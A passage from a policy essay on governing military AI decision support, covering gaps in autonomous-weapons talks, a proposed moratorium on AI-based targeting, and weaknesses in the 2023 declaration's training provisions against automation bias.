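These talks cover only part of the problem, because decision support leaves the choice to a person and so falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. SIPRI (2025) notes that countries have long discussed autonomous weapons in international talks, but governments have yet to decide where decision support belongs. Separate UN exchanges in June 2026 covered military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting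 decisions until rules are in place.

Such a moratorium would prevent officers from trusting an AI's target list too much. But it would also rule out some uses of AI that might have caught the error at Minab, and it would leave the old database unchanged. It would not apply to a report to a minister that an adversary is preparing to attack, since nobody is choosing a target then.

The 2023 declaration applies to that kind of report if it comes from a military system, but it lets each government decide what the training covers and has no provision for testing the results. A country could give its officers a one-hour lecture on automation bias and say it had complied, without checking whether they had become better at spotting a wrong report.
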